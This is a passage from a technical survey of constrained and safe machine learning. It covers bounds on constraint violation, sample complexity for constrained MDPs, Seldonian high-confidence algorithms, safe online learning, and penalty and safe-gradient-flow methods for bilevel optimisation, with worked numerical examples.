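The bound also depends on how independent the constraints are. Suppose two classifiers score the same kind of harm and the developer limits both scores. If the constraints change in unrelated directions as the outputs change, and the other constants are still 1, the bound at ν = 0.01 is 0.85. If the directions have a correlation of 0.99, σ falls to 0.1 and the bound rises to 5.9. Strict fairness limits also lower σ and raise the bound, because the slope of the KL divergence approaches zero as two predictions become identical.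 Elenter and colleagues note that practitioners have little control over this independence condition, unlike the other regularity conditions.

*Near-exact training at each multiplier.* The theorem assumes an optimal multiplier and an exact minimiser. Elenter and colleagues also analyse runs in which each round ends within ρ of the lowest Lagrangian value. For the best multiplier found, they replace Mν(1 + ‖λ‖₁) under the square root with

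Mν(1 + ‖λ‖₁) + ρ + ηS²/2,

where η is the step size for the multiplier and S² bounds the average squared size of the sampled constraint values. With ρ = 0.01 and a negligible step size, the bound in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.73. Even a network with ν = 0 would have a bound of 0.42, so making the network larger eventually stops helping.

Nobody can measure ρ for a typical deep network, because that would require knowing the global minimum of a non-convex function. The papers rely on theory and experience suggesting that large networks usually train well. In their experiments, Chamon and colleagues updated the multiplier once per pass through the data instead of training to completion at each value, and acknowledged that their convergence guarantee no longer applied.

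In one of their experiments, they trained an image classifier with a limit on its loss on deliberately distorted images. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training, then ended between 0 and 0.5. The factor 1 + ‖λ‖₁ would therefore be more than 130 times as large at the early multiplier as at the final one. The constrained runs needed two to five times as many passes through the data as ordinary training on distorted images.

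### Newer results

*AL-CoLe* (2025) removes ν from the violation bound by using an augmented Lagrangian. It proves that, with high probability, the violation is no larger than the estimation error. In the two-model problem with λ = 0, the augmented Lagrangian is c/2 for A and 1 for B, so minimising it selects the safe model, B, whenever the penalty coefficient c is above 2. The theorem compares the learned model with the best safe model in the same class. Representation error can therefore still make the learned model less useful, because a small network's best safe model may be poor.

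The result also assumes exact minimisation of the augmented Lagrangian, which is no easier for a deep network than minimising the ordinary Lagrangian. Rahimi and colleagues object that augmented-Lagrangian guarantees for constrained learning need restrictive second-order conditions.

Limits on every input add another source of representation error. Boero and colleagues show that if the learner solves the constrained problem on the sample, a limited model class affects only the bound on the objective. That problem is hard to solve when the model is a neural network, so they use the dual, which has a separate multiplier for every training example. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) replaces these multipliers with a parametrised function, which cannot match the ideal multipliers exactly. Its bounds on violation and lost performance depend on this mismatch, the model's representation error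 and the estimation error, and they reach zero only when all three errors are zero.

Rahimi and colleagues let the model class grow with the amount of data. A zero duality gap requires a class rich enough to approximate spliced functions, but learning from limited data is easier with a small class. Earlier work used one fixed class for both purposes, which is why its bounds include a residual error. The new method searches a set of kernel models, which are weighted sums of similarity functions, and enlarges the set slowly enough that estimation error keeps shrinking.

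Some violation can still remain in the limit. Rahimi and colleagues call the amount the *closure–realisation gap*, which measures how far the constraint values implied by the dual function can be from those of actual optimal models. In the two-model problem, the slope of the dual function jumps from 1 to −1 at λ = 1/2, and neither model has a constraint value in between. If the dual function has no such jump at its optimum, the gap is zero and a single model can be both nearly optimal and nearly feasible.

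This avoids the fixed ν, but the theorem covers kernel models, not deep networks. It also assumes that the learned models approach optimal models for the full population as the sample grows.

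## Finite data: the cost of never violating the constraint

A model that meets its limit on a sample can still exceed it in use. For example, a chat model with a true harm rate of 1.2 per cent exceeds a limit of 1 per cent. It gives 12 harmful answers on average per 1,000 test prompts, but in about 35 per cent of such tests it gives 10 or fewer and so appears to meet the limit.

Training makes this more likely, because an optimiser pushes harm up to the limit the sample permits. In the hand-solved problem of minimising (y − 2)² subject to y ≤ 1, a developer who did not know the limit might estimate it by averaging 10,000 measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate would typically miss by about 0.01. The optimiser would set y equal to the estimate, so y would exceed the true limit whenever the estimate was too high, which is half the time. With a million measurements, the violations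 would be ten times smaller but just as frequent.

To make violations rare, the developer can *tighten* the constraint by subtracting a margin Δ from the estimated limit. With 10,000 measurements, a margin of 0.0164 reduces the chance of a violation to 5 per cent, and one of 0.0233 reduces it to 1 per cent.

The margin Δ raises the loss. If the estimate happens to be right, then y = 1 − Δ and the loss is (1 + Δ)², which is 2Δ + Δ² above the best feasible value of 1. The coefficient 2 is the multiplier λ*, the rate at which the loss rises as the limit tightens from its original value. The Δ² term appears because the multiplier rises to 2 + 2Δ as the limit tightens. At Δ = 0.0164, the loss rises by 0.033. Four times as many measurements would halve the margin at the same confidence and roughly halve this increase.

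### Relaxed and strict feasibility

In a CMDP, the developer usually has to estimate how the environment responds to each action, and errors in that estimate affect both reward and cost. Researchers set the learner one of two targets, both of which require, with high probability, an expected reward within ε of the best any feasible policy can achieve. *Relaxed feasibility* allows an expected cost of up to b + ε, while *strict feasibility* allows at most b.

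Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data each target needs when the developer has a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. Their method for strict feasibility has three steps:

1. Draw N next states for every pair of state and action, and use the observed frequencies as estimated probabilities.
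2. Tighten the limit by Δ.
3. Solve the estimated problem with multiplier updates, and return a random mixture of the policies from all rounds.

The margin Δ has to cover two errors. The returned policy's estimated cost can exceed the tightened limit, b − Δ, by the optimisation error, and its true cost can exceed its estimated cost by the estimation error. If the two errors add up to at most Δ, the true cost is at most b. Stopping the optimiser early therefore leaves less of the margin for estimation error.

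Reward falls because the tightened limit can exclude the best feasible policy. The limit is tightened by Δ and that policy's estimated cost can be Δ too high, so the policy can miss the tightened limit by 2Δ. The lost reward is at most 2Δ times the Lagrange multiplier of the estimated problem. If reward and cost lie between 0 and 1 per step and an episode has H steps (or H = 1/(1 − β) with discount factor β), the multiplier is at most about 2H/ζ, where ζ is the Slater margin. Keeping the lost reward below ε therefore requires Δ of order ζε/H.

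With N samples, the error in the estimated cost is about √(H³/N), ignoring constants and logarithms. Relaxed feasibility requires an error of order ε, so N must be about H³/ε². Strict feasibility requires an error of order ζε/H, so N must be about H⁵/(ζ²ε²).

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, removed the simulator. Their learner begins every episode at the start and can reach other states only by acting. With S states and A actions, it needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict. For 20 states, 4 actions, H = 10 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible reward), again without constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

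| | ζ = 1 | ζ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed: SAH³/ε² | 80,000 episodes | 80,000 episodes |
| Strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | 8 million episodes | 800 million episodes |
| Ratio: H²/ζ² | 100 | 10,000 |

An episode's cost is at most H, so ζ/H is the Slater margin as a share of the largest possible cost. A margin of 10 per cent multiplies the data needed by 100, and one of 1 per cent multiplies it by 10,000.

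The relaxed bound does not contain ζ because the method loosens the limit by ε/2 before solving the estimated problem. The loosened problem has a margin of at least ε/2 no matter how small ζ is, which keeps the multiplier from growing too large.

Most of the extra data for strict feasibility goes towards keeping the reward high. A developer with less data can use a larger margin Δ and still return a policy within the limit, but may lose reward. Using the safest policy in a share Δ/ζ of episodes and the best policy in the rest gives an expected cost at least Δ below the limit and a reward at most HΔ/ζ below the best. With ζ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, about 320,000 episodes are enough, but the policy can lose up to 5 of a possible 10 units of reward, plus the estimation error.

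Computing time grows even faster than data. The strict method of Liu and colleagues updates the multiplier on the order of H⁶/(ζ⁴ε²) times before each episode, and each update requires solving a planning problem. In the example, this means a million updates per episode at ζ = 1 and ten billion at ζ = 0.1.

### What the lower bounds establish

No algorithm can avoid the factor 1/ζ² in general. Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of CMDPs in which every algorithm that achieves strict feasibility with high probability needs at least on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) samples from the simulator. These CMDPs have the same rewards and costs and differ only in some of their transition probabilities, so the learner needs enough data to tell them apart. A small error e in the estimated cost can make the best policy look infeasible, and avoiding that policy can lose about He/ζ of reward. To keep this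 loss below ε, the learner must know the cost to within about ζε/H, the same accuracy their method requires.

If the developer accepts a small violation of the constraint (relaxed feasibility), the number of samples needed matches the known lower bound for learning without a constraint. The safety limit therefore adds almost nothing to the data requirement.

The strict bound describes the worst case, and a particular environment can be much easier. Liu and colleagues extend the bound to online learning by noting that a simulator can generate whole episodes. An online method that beat the bound could therefore be run on a simulator and beat it there too, which the original bound rules out. The original bound counts single transitions under discounting, so the extension also depends on converting it to episodes of fixed length.

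The same pattern holds for systems that run indefinitely, such as a sensor network with a limit on its average power use. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) gives a method that needs on the order of SA(B + H)/ε² samples for relaxed feasibility and 1/ζ² times as many for strict feasibility. Here B bounds the time the system takes to settle into the states it keeps revisiting, and H measures how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost. The margin ζ is now an average per step, so a margin of 0.1 again multiplies the data by 100. The paper also proves that the factor 1/ζ² is unavoidable, although the part of the lower bound that contains B covers only methods that sample every state and action equally often.

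In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025), the relaxed bound grows in proportion to the number of constraints, d, and the strict bound grows as d³. Going from one constraint to five therefore multiplies the relaxed bound by 5 and the strict bound by 125. These are upper bounds, so a developer with five constraints may need less data.

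### Seldonian algorithms

The lower bound applies to algorithms that must always return a policy with nearly the best reward. An algorithm that may return nothing escapes it. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed such a design and named it *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. For a dataset D, let a(D) be the model that the algorithm returns and g(a(D)) its true constraint violation. The algorithm is Seldonian if

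P[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ.

The typical algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to choose a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass a safety test. It uses the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's violation. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", which counts as safe.

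The test needs data not used in training because training selected the candidate partly for looking safe on the training data. Thomas and colleagues point out that, on a small dataset, a penalty method can select a model whose measured unfairness is zero but whose true unfairness is large.

The amount of data the test needs depends on the confidence bound. Suppose a candidate gives harmful answers to 0.5 per cent of test prompts, the limit is 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent. The candidate needs about 60,000 prompts to pass with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of bounded costs, and about 540 with Student's t-test.

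The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which can be badly wrong when harms are rare. A model with a true harm rate of 2 per cent has a 13 per cent chance of giving no harmful answers to 100 prompts. When that happens, the measured standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound is also zero and the model passes. This happens far more often than the 5 per cent limit the test is meant to guarantee. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions like this one.

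They tested the approach on three tasks:

- *Predicting grades.* From the entrance exam scores of 43,303 Brazilian students, the algorithms predicted average grades over the first three semesters. Three standard methods tended to predict grades too high for men and too low for women. The two Seldonian variants kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a confidence of about 95 per cent.
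- *Classifying students.* The algorithms predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. Over 250 trials, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian methods reliably met all five. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one. The Seldonian methods lost little accuracy, but with too little data they often returned no solution.
- *Insulin doses.* In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the algorithms adjusted the doses that a patient injects before meals. A standard algorithm had a penalty for low blood sugar in its objective, yet often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

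In the insulin task, "safe" meant no worse than the existing treatment, a weaker requirement than a fixed limit on low blood sugar. The existing treatment also gave the algorithm a fallback. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, notes that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" would satisfy the definition, so designers should try to make that answer rare. For a new product with no safe predecessor, "no solution found" means not deploying the product.

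The definition limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe model, not how likely a returned model is to be unsafe. If a developer's training method produces only unsafe candidates, up to 5 per cent of runs can still return a model, and every returned model will be unsafe. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of returning an unsafe model. If ten unsafe candidates are each tested on fresh data and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The developer can keep this overall chance at or below δ by dividing δ by the number of planned attempts and using the result as the limit for each test.

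Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the same kind of test to language models. During training, they limit the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, so that the candidate is more likely to pass. They make this safety margin larger than the test requires, because repeatedly evaluating the cost on the same data makes the results too optimistic. The test cannot detect errors in the learned model that provides the cost.

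This approach is less useful to a developer who buys a finished model. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) observes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a model that a third party has already trained.

### Safety while the system is still learning

A learner may violate the constraint during training even if its final policy is safe. The online method of Liu and colleagues deliberately underestimates costs so that the learner explores, and it guarantees zero violation only on average over all the policies it used. Ignoring constants and the optimisation error, their bound on the total excess cost after K episodes is √(SAH³K) − KΔ. In the example above with ζ = 1 and Δ of about 0.1, this bound rises to 200,000 units of cost after 2 million episodes and returns to zero after 8 million. The bound is on soft violation, which lets later, cautious episodes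 offset earlier violations.

Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove zero violation in every round for a different problem, online convex optimisation. In each round the learner makes a choice, then sees that round's loss and constraint functions, both of which may change before the next round. The proof needs three main things besides convexity and smoothness:

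- The learner knows a safe choice for the first round.
- Between rounds, the constraint value of any choice changes by at most a known amount.
- In every round, some choice satisfies the constraint with at least a fixed margin.

Their simplest algorithm tightens the last round's constraint by the most it could have changed, then solves the problem with the tightened constraint. If the limit on y was 1 in the last round and can move by at most 0.01, then y = 0.99 is certain to be safe now. If the limit stays at 1, the tightening raises the loss by 2 × 0.01 + 0.01² = 0.0201, by the same formula as before. A more efficient version replaces the constrained problem in each round with an ordinary minimisation at the current multiplier, and keeps every round safe by using two step sizes for the multiplier.

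Slow change matters for performance as well as safety. Over T rounds, the total extra loss compared with the best safe choice in each round grows as √((V_f + V_g)T), where V_f and V_g are the total changes in the losses and constraints. If the losses are fixed and the constraint moves by 0.01 each round, the bound on the average extra loss is of order √0.01 = 0.1 and does not shrink as T grows. A sudden large change would make safety impossible to guarantee, because the learner must choose before it sees the new constraint.

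The learner in this setting also sees the whole constraint function, without noise, after each round, so it knows how unsafe every other choice would have been, whereas a robot observes only the costs of the actions it took. Liu and colleagues list the assumptions that reinforcement learning researchers have used to make up for this missing information: regular safety functions, a known safe action in every state, or a known safe policy whose true cost is also known.

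The last assumption allows a simple form of exploration. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 1, the known policy costs 0.5 and no episode can cost more than 10. The robot can then try an untested policy in 5.2 per cent of episodes, chosen at random, because 0.948 × 0.5 + 0.052 × 10 is just under 1. This limits only the expected cost, and a single trial can still cost 10. If the known policy costs 0.95, the share falls to about 0.55 per cent, and collecting the same amount of exploratory data takes more than nine times as many episodes.

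## Replacing a lower-level problem by a penalty

When safety is the upper-level objective of a bilevel problem, the developer chooses x, such as the data mix, to minimise F(x, y), where the trained model y minimises the training loss G(x, ·). To improve x, the developer needs to know how changing it would change y, but retraining fully after every small change takes too much computation. Researchers avoid this retraining in three main ways.

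### Differentiate the solution, differentiate the training, or penalise the gap

*Implicit differentiation.* If G(x, ·) has a single minimiser y*(x), its gradient in y is zero there. Differentiating that condition with respect to x gives

dy*/dx = −(∇²_yy G)⁻¹ ∇²_yx G,

and the chain rule then gives the gradient of F(x, y*(x)). For G = (y − x)², the formula gives a slope of 1, which is right because y* = x. PARL uses this approach. It needs an invertible matrix of second derivatives, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, so algorithms have to approximate the inverse. Constraints on y add a further difficulty. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Penalty-Based Bilevel Methods*, give the example of F = y and G = (x − y)² with the constraint y ≤ x/2. The learner chooses y = x when x is negative and y = x/2 when x is positive, so F has a kink at x = 0 and no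 gradient there.

The developer can instead use unrolling, which replaces y*(x) with the result of a fixed number of training steps and differentiates through them. With G = (y − x)², ten gradient steps of size 0.1 from y = 0 reach 0.89x, so the computed slope of y*(x) is 0.89 instead of 1. More steps reduce this error but take more memory and computation. A training step that moves y back into a constraint set is also hard to differentiate.

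*A penalty on the lower-level gap.* Let v(x) be the smallest value of G(x, ·). Then y is optimal exactly when G(x, y) − v(x) ≤ 0, and the developer can penalise this constraint like any other:

minimise F(x, y) + γ[G(x, y) − v(x)].

This is the *value-function* approach. Under conditions described below, the gradient of v is ∇ₓG(x, y*) for any lower-level minimiser y*, because the derivative of G with respect to y is zero at that point. The method therefore needs only first derivatives, which ordinary training software computes.

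### Why a finite weight may not be exact

The constraint G(x, y) − v(x) ≤ 0 has no Slater margin, as in the earlier search for the most useful of the safest models. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A novel approach for bilevel programs based on Wolfe duality*, recall that it also fails the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition, a standard test for the existence of well-behaved multipliers, at every feasible point. For a single smooth inequality, this test requires a direction in which the active constraint decreases, but the lower-level gap is never negative, so it cannot decrease from zero. The most popular alternative replaces the lower level with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, and it also fails the test at every feasible point. Li and colleagues' own reformulation can pass at some points, but solving it directly did not work very well in their experiments, so they had to relax it.

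A small example shows what goes wrong:

minimise −y subject to y minimising y².

The only feasible choice is y = 0. A multiplier λ would have to satisfy −1 + 2λy = 0 there, which is impossible. The penalised objective is −y + γy², and its minimum is at

y = 1/(2γ), where the lower-level gap is 1/(4γ²).

At γ = 100, y is 0.005 and the gap is 0.000025. Both shrink as γ grows but never reach zero, for the same reason as with a squared penalty on an ordinary constraint.

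If the lower-level loss were |y|, any weight above 1 would give exactly y = 0, but training losses are usually smooth. When the lower level is smooth and unconstrained, a finite weight can give the exact solution only if F is also flat in y at that solution, so that the developer gains nothing, to first order, from slightly worse training.

### How close a finite weight comes

Shen, Xiao and Chen (2023), in *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method*, bound the remaining error. Let S(x) be the set of lower-level minimisers. A penalty p(x, y) is a *squared-distance bound* with constant ρ if it is never negative, is zero exactly when y is in S(x), and satisfies

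(distance from y to S(x))² ≤ ρ·p(x, y).

For G = y², the gap is y² and ρ is 1. For the flatter G = 0.01y², ρ is 100, so the same gap allows ten times the distance from the minimiser.

Now relax the bilevel problem by allowing p(x, y) ≤ ε, and suppose that F changes by at most L per unit change in y. Shen and colleagues show that

- every feasible y is within √(ρε) of a lower-level solution;
- the best value of F differs from the true bilevel optimum by at most L√(ρε).

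The first result follows from the definition. The second follows from moving y in the best relaxed solution to the nearest point in S(x), which raises F by at most L√(ρε) and gives a feasible point of the original problem. In the example with ε = 0.0001, the relaxed solution is y = 0.01 and F is −0.01, so both bounds hold with equality.

If F measures harm, the relaxed optimum can understate the harm of the best fully trained model but cannot overstate it. When S(x) contains several models, the one nearest the relaxed solution may also be safer than the one training would return.

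The penalty weight needed for a given ε follows from the same kind of argument as the earlier bound for ordinary penalties. Let F* be the true bilevel optimum, and suppose the optimiser returns a point whose penalised value is within e of the lowest possible. Then F(x, y) + γp ≤ F* + e. Moving y to S(x) raises F by at most L√(ρp), so F(x, y) is at least F* − L√(ρp), and therefore

γp − L√(ρp) ≤ e.

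With exact optimisation, e is 0 and p is at most L²ρ/γ², so a weight of L√(ρ/ε) keeps the gap at most ε. The order ε^(−1/2) is unavoidable, because the gap in the example is 1/(4γ²), which is at most ε only if γ is at least 1/(2√ε).

At γ = 100 and e = 0.01, the optimiser can stop early at y = 0.015. This point is three times as far from the lower-level solution as the exact minimiser, and its gap is nine times as large. The inequality above limits the gap to 0.00026, close to the actual worst case of 0.000225.

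### Conditions on training, and the number of steps

The lower-level gap is a squared-distance bound if G has smooth gradients in y and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality that PARL also assumes:

‖∇_y G(x, y)‖² ≥ (1/μ)·[G(x, y) − v(x)].

A large gap therefore always comes with a large gradient, even if G is not convex. Shen and colleagues cite evidence that the inequality holds for policy optimisation under some parametrisations and for the losses of some very large networks. (They set ρ = μ, but G = y² has μ = 1/4 and ρ = 1, so the constant should be 4μ. The rates do not change.)

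The PL inequality also bounds the lower-level gap when the optimiser finds only a local minimum of the penalised objective. At such a point, ∇_y F + γ∇_y G = 0, so ∇_y G has length at most L/γ and the gap is at most μL²/γ². In the example, this bound equals 1/(4γ²). A local minimum is therefore nearly optimal for the lower level, although another x might give a much better F.

Shen and colleagues' algorithm, V-PBGD, repeats three steps:

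1. Hold x fixed and take several gradient steps on G, starting from the current y, to get an approximately trained model ŷ.
2. Use ∇ₓG(x, ŷ) as an estimate of the gradient of v.
3. Take one gradient step on the penalised objective, changing x and y together.

The algorithm thus trains two models, ŷ to minimise only the training loss and y to balance that loss against F. The number of inner-loop steps grows only logarithmically, because gradient descent under the PL inequality shrinks the gap by a constant factor at each step.

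The outer loop is slower because a large γ requires small steps, as with a squared penalty. Here the steps are of order 1/γ, so reducing the average squared gradient to ε takes on the order of γ/ε updates. With γ of order ε^(−1/2), this is ε^(−3/2) updates, ignoring constants and logarithms. At ε = 0.0001, the method needs about a million updates, compared with 10,000 for gradient descent on an objective whose curvature does not depend on ε. The guarantee covers only the gradient of the penalised objective, so the developer may not have found the best x.

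The large weight γ requires even more computation when gradients are estimated from random samples, because it multiplies any error in the estimated gradient of v. The noise terms in the bound for the stochastic version grow with γ². At ε = 0.01 and γ = 10, reducing them to ε takes batches of about 10,000 samples in the outer loop and 10⁸ inner steps per update. These figures are upper bounds and again omit constants, but the exponents help explain why the choice of γ matters so much.

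### False solutions from penalising the gradient

A developer could avoid estimating v(x) by penalising ‖∇_y G‖² instead. Under the PL inequality, this penalty is zero exactly at the lower-level solutions and is a squared-distance bound, so the results about global solutions still apply. However, gradient descent can end at a point that is not a global solution.

Shen and colleagues give the example

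minimise sin²(y − 2π/3) subject to y minimising y² + 2 sin² y.

The only lower-level solution is y = 0, where the upper-level objective is 0.75. The gradient penalty is (2y + 2 sin 2y)², and its derivative is

8(y + sin 2y)(1 + 2 cos 2y).

At y = 2π/3, or about 2.09, the second bracket is zero and the upper-level objective has its minimum, so this point is a local minimum of the penalised objective for every γ. At γ = 1,000, the penalised objective is about 6,000 at 2π/3 and 0.75 at y = 0, but gradient descent that starts near 2π/3 still ends there. The training loss at 2π/3 is 5.9 above its minimum.

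Penalising the gap removes the false solution at 2π/3, because the slope of the training loss there is about 2.5, which pushes y towards zero. For any penalty weight γ of 1 or more, the penalised objective has only one stationary point, which is at y = −0.015 when γ = 10.

The two penalties differ because the derivative of the squared gradient contains the second derivative of G, which is zero at 2π/3. To rule out false solutions, Shen and colleagues require the second derivatives of G to stay away from zero in every direction of y wherever y is not optimal. A large neural network with many nearly flat directions is unlikely to meet this condition.

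Penalising the unsquared norm, ‖∇_y G‖, makes the penalty exact at a finite weight again. For G = y², the penalty is 2|y|, and any γ above 1/2 gives exactly y = 0. In general, a weight above L√μ makes every global solution of the penalised problem a solution of the bilevel problem. The method needs on the order of 1/ε updates, but each update uses second derivatives and solves a subproblem. The false solution at 2π/3 also remains, since the result for local solutions requires ‖∇_y G‖ to be convex in y.

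### Lower levels with their own constraints

A learner may have constraints too, as in the bilevel problem with a safety budget. Shen and colleagues cover constraint sets that do not depend on x. At a constrained minimum, the gradient of G need not be zero, so the gap can grow in proportion to the distance from the solution rather than the square of that distance. If G is convex in y and grows at least quadratically away from its minimisers, the earlier rates still hold. Without convexity, they assume quadratic growth and a bound on the distance in terms of the projected gradient. Under these assumptions, the penalty weight rises to order 1/ε and the number of updates to order ε⁻².

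When the designer's choice also changes the learner's constraints, as when x includes the cost model, v(x) is often not smooth. Yao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Lower-Level Constraints in Bilevel Optimization*, replace the ordinary gap with a smooth one. Let h(x, y) ≤ 0 be the lower-level constraint and ℓ(x, y, z) = G(x, y) + z·h(x, y) its Lagrangian. With both smoothing parameters set to 1, their *regularised gap* is the maximum, over models θ and multipliers λ ≥ 0, of

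ℓ(x, y, λ) − ½‖λ − z‖² − ℓ(x, θ, z) − ½‖θ − y‖².

The gap compares the current pair (y, z) with a better model θ and a multiplier λ that gives a larger penalty, and its squared terms discourage large changes. If G and h are convex in y and the lower-level solutions have multipliers, the gap is zero exactly when y solves the lower level and z is a correct multiplier.

The smooth gap replaces the lower-level constraint, so a small gap does not mean the learner is strictly within its limit. For example, the lower level could be the hand-solved problem of minimising (y − 2)² subject to y ≤ 1. If y exceeds the limit by u, the regularised gap is at least u²/2 and can equal it. A gap of 0.0001 therefore allows a violation of up to 0.014.

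BiC-GAFFA, Yao and colleagues' algorithm, has no inner loop and increases the penalty weight as it runs. If the weight after K updates is of order K^r, with r between 0 and 1/2, the gap shrinks as K^(−r) and the squared stationarity error of the penalised problem shrinks as K^(−(1−2r)). Raising r therefore makes the gap shrink faster but slows the decrease in stationarity error. At r = 1/3, the gap and the squared error both shrink as K^(−1/3), so reducing them to 0.01 takes about a million updates. By the square-root relation in the example, the violation could still be of order 0.1 at that point.

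In one experiment, BiC-GAFFA tuned the settings of a regression model on 100 validation examples. Its validation error was 7.3, half that of the next-best method (14.6). Its test error was 22.3 against 25.4, so much of the improvement did not carry over to new data. The same could happen to a developer who tunes a data mix against a small set of safety tests.

*An Augmented Lagrangian Value Function Method for Lower-level Constrained Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (Nie, Li and Wen, 2025) allows noisy gradients. Its method computes the best lower-level value from a smoothed augmented Lagrangian, then penalises the gap with weight c₁ and the squared violation of the learner's constraints with weight c₂. It assumes that G is strongly convex in y, the constraints are convex, a Slater margin exists for every x, and the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent.

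For accuracy ε, their theorem sets c₁ to order ε⁻¹ and c₂ to order ε⁻³, and the violation is then at most about 1.5ε. If c is the larger of the two weights, the algorithm needs on the order of cε⁻² samples for the upper level and c·c₁²·ε⁻² for the lower. Nie and colleagues note that with these weights, the orders become ε⁻⁵ and ε⁻⁷. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 and 10 million samples at ε = 0.1, and 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁴ at ε = 0.01.

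### Smaller weights and larger steps

Jiang and colleagues show that the slow outer loop results partly from updating x and y together. For example, if F = −y and G = (y − x)², the penalised objective −y + γ(y − x)² has a curvature of up to 4γ in x and y jointly. Minimising over y first gives −x − 1/(4γ), which has no curvature in x. More generally, they prove that for strongly convex lower levels, the curvature in x after this minimisation stays bounded as γ grows. The step size then need not shrink, and the number of outer updates falls from ε^(−3/2) to ε⁻¹.

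Jiang and colleagues also propose PBGD-Free, which needs less computation because it does not compute the fully trained model ŷ. It updates x with ∇ₓF alone and drops the term γ[∇ₓG(x, y) − ∇ₓG(x, ŷ)]. In the example above, ∇ₓF is zero and the dropped term is the entire slope, so the method never changes x. They acknowledge that PBGD-Free can fail to converge without a further condition.

That condition is *flatness*, which requires F to change little with y near the lower-level solution but allows it to be steep elsewhere. Suppose G = y², so the lower-level solution is y = 0, and F falls at rate s as y increases near it. Minimising F + γG then gives y = s/(2γ), so keeping y within 0.005 of the solution takes γ = 100 when s is 1 but only γ = 10 when s is 0.1. Under flatness, the dropped term is negligible and PBGD-Free converges as fast as gradient descent. Jiang and colleagues report that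 the condition held in a test on fine-tuning language models.

PBGD-Free does not work for the developer who selects fine-tuning data to reduce harm. The harm C(y) depends on the data mix x only through the trained model, so ∇ₓF is zero and the method leaves the data mix unchanged. It suits problems in which x also appears directly in the upper-level objective.

The table lists the orders of growth, without constants and logarithms. The figures for Yao and colleagues use r = 1/3.

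| Method | Lower level | Penalty weight | Updates of x | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, gap | PL, no constraints | ε^(−1/2) | ε^(−3/2) | 1,000 |
| The same, fixed constraints | convex, quadratic growth | ε^(−1/2) | ε^(−3/2) | 1,000 |
| The same, fixed constraints | non-convex, quadratic growth and error bound | ε⁻¹ | ε⁻² | 10,000 |
| Shen and colleagues, unsquared gradient norm | PL, with second derivatives | constant | ε⁻¹ | 100 |
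| Yao and colleagues | convex, constraints may depend on x | grows during the run | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ |
| Nie and colleagues | strongly convex, noisy gradients | ε⁻¹ and ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Jiang and colleagues, y before x | strongly convex, fixed constraints | ε^(−1/2) | ε⁻¹ | 100 |
| Jiang and colleagues, PBGD-Free | strongly convex, F flat | can be smaller | ε⁻¹ | 100 |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because ε measures slightly different errors across them and one update can take far more computation in some methods than in others. None of the strongly convex or convex rows covers training a whole neural network.

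### Safe gradient flow

A penalty allows y to leave the lower-level optimum and then pulls it back. A *safe gradient flow* restricts the direction of movement instead. It borrows the safety filter from control engineering, which changes a planned action as little as necessary to keep a system within its limits. The planned action here is steepest descent on F. At each moment, the flow moves x and y in the direction closest to −∇F that satisfies

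d/dt ∇_y G(x, y) = −α∇_y G(x, y).

The lower-level gradient then shrinks as e^(−αt), whatever F is, and it stays at zero if it starts there.

Let F = x²/2 − y and G = (y − x)², so the bilevel solution is x = y = 1. A penalty method ends at x = 1 and y = 1 + 1/(2γ), which is 1.05 at γ = 10. If the flow starts at x = y = 0, the condition requires x and y to change at the same rate. Steepest descent would change x at rate −x and y at rate 1. The closest direction with equal rates changes both at (1 − x)/2, so they rise together towards 1 and the lower-level gap stays at zero. If y starts 1 above x, with α = 1, the difference falls below 0.01 by time 5.

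If the developer stops this flow early, x may be worse than necessary, but y is still the fully trained model for that x, which stopping a penalty method early does not guarantee.

The condition is a system of equations with one equation per parameter of y, so it needs the same second derivatives as implicit differentiation. A cheaper filter uses a single inequality. Let R = ‖∇_y G‖² − τ², where τ is a tolerance, and require dR/dt ≤ −αR. If R starts at or below zero, it stays there, and under the PL inequality the lower-level gap never exceeds μτ². The closest permitted direction is

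−∇F − max(0, (αR − ∇R·∇F)/‖∇R‖²)·∇R.

The fraction acts as a multiplier that the algorithm recalculates at every moment, and it has no effect when steepest descent on F already meets the condition. Computing ∇R takes only one Hessian-vector product.

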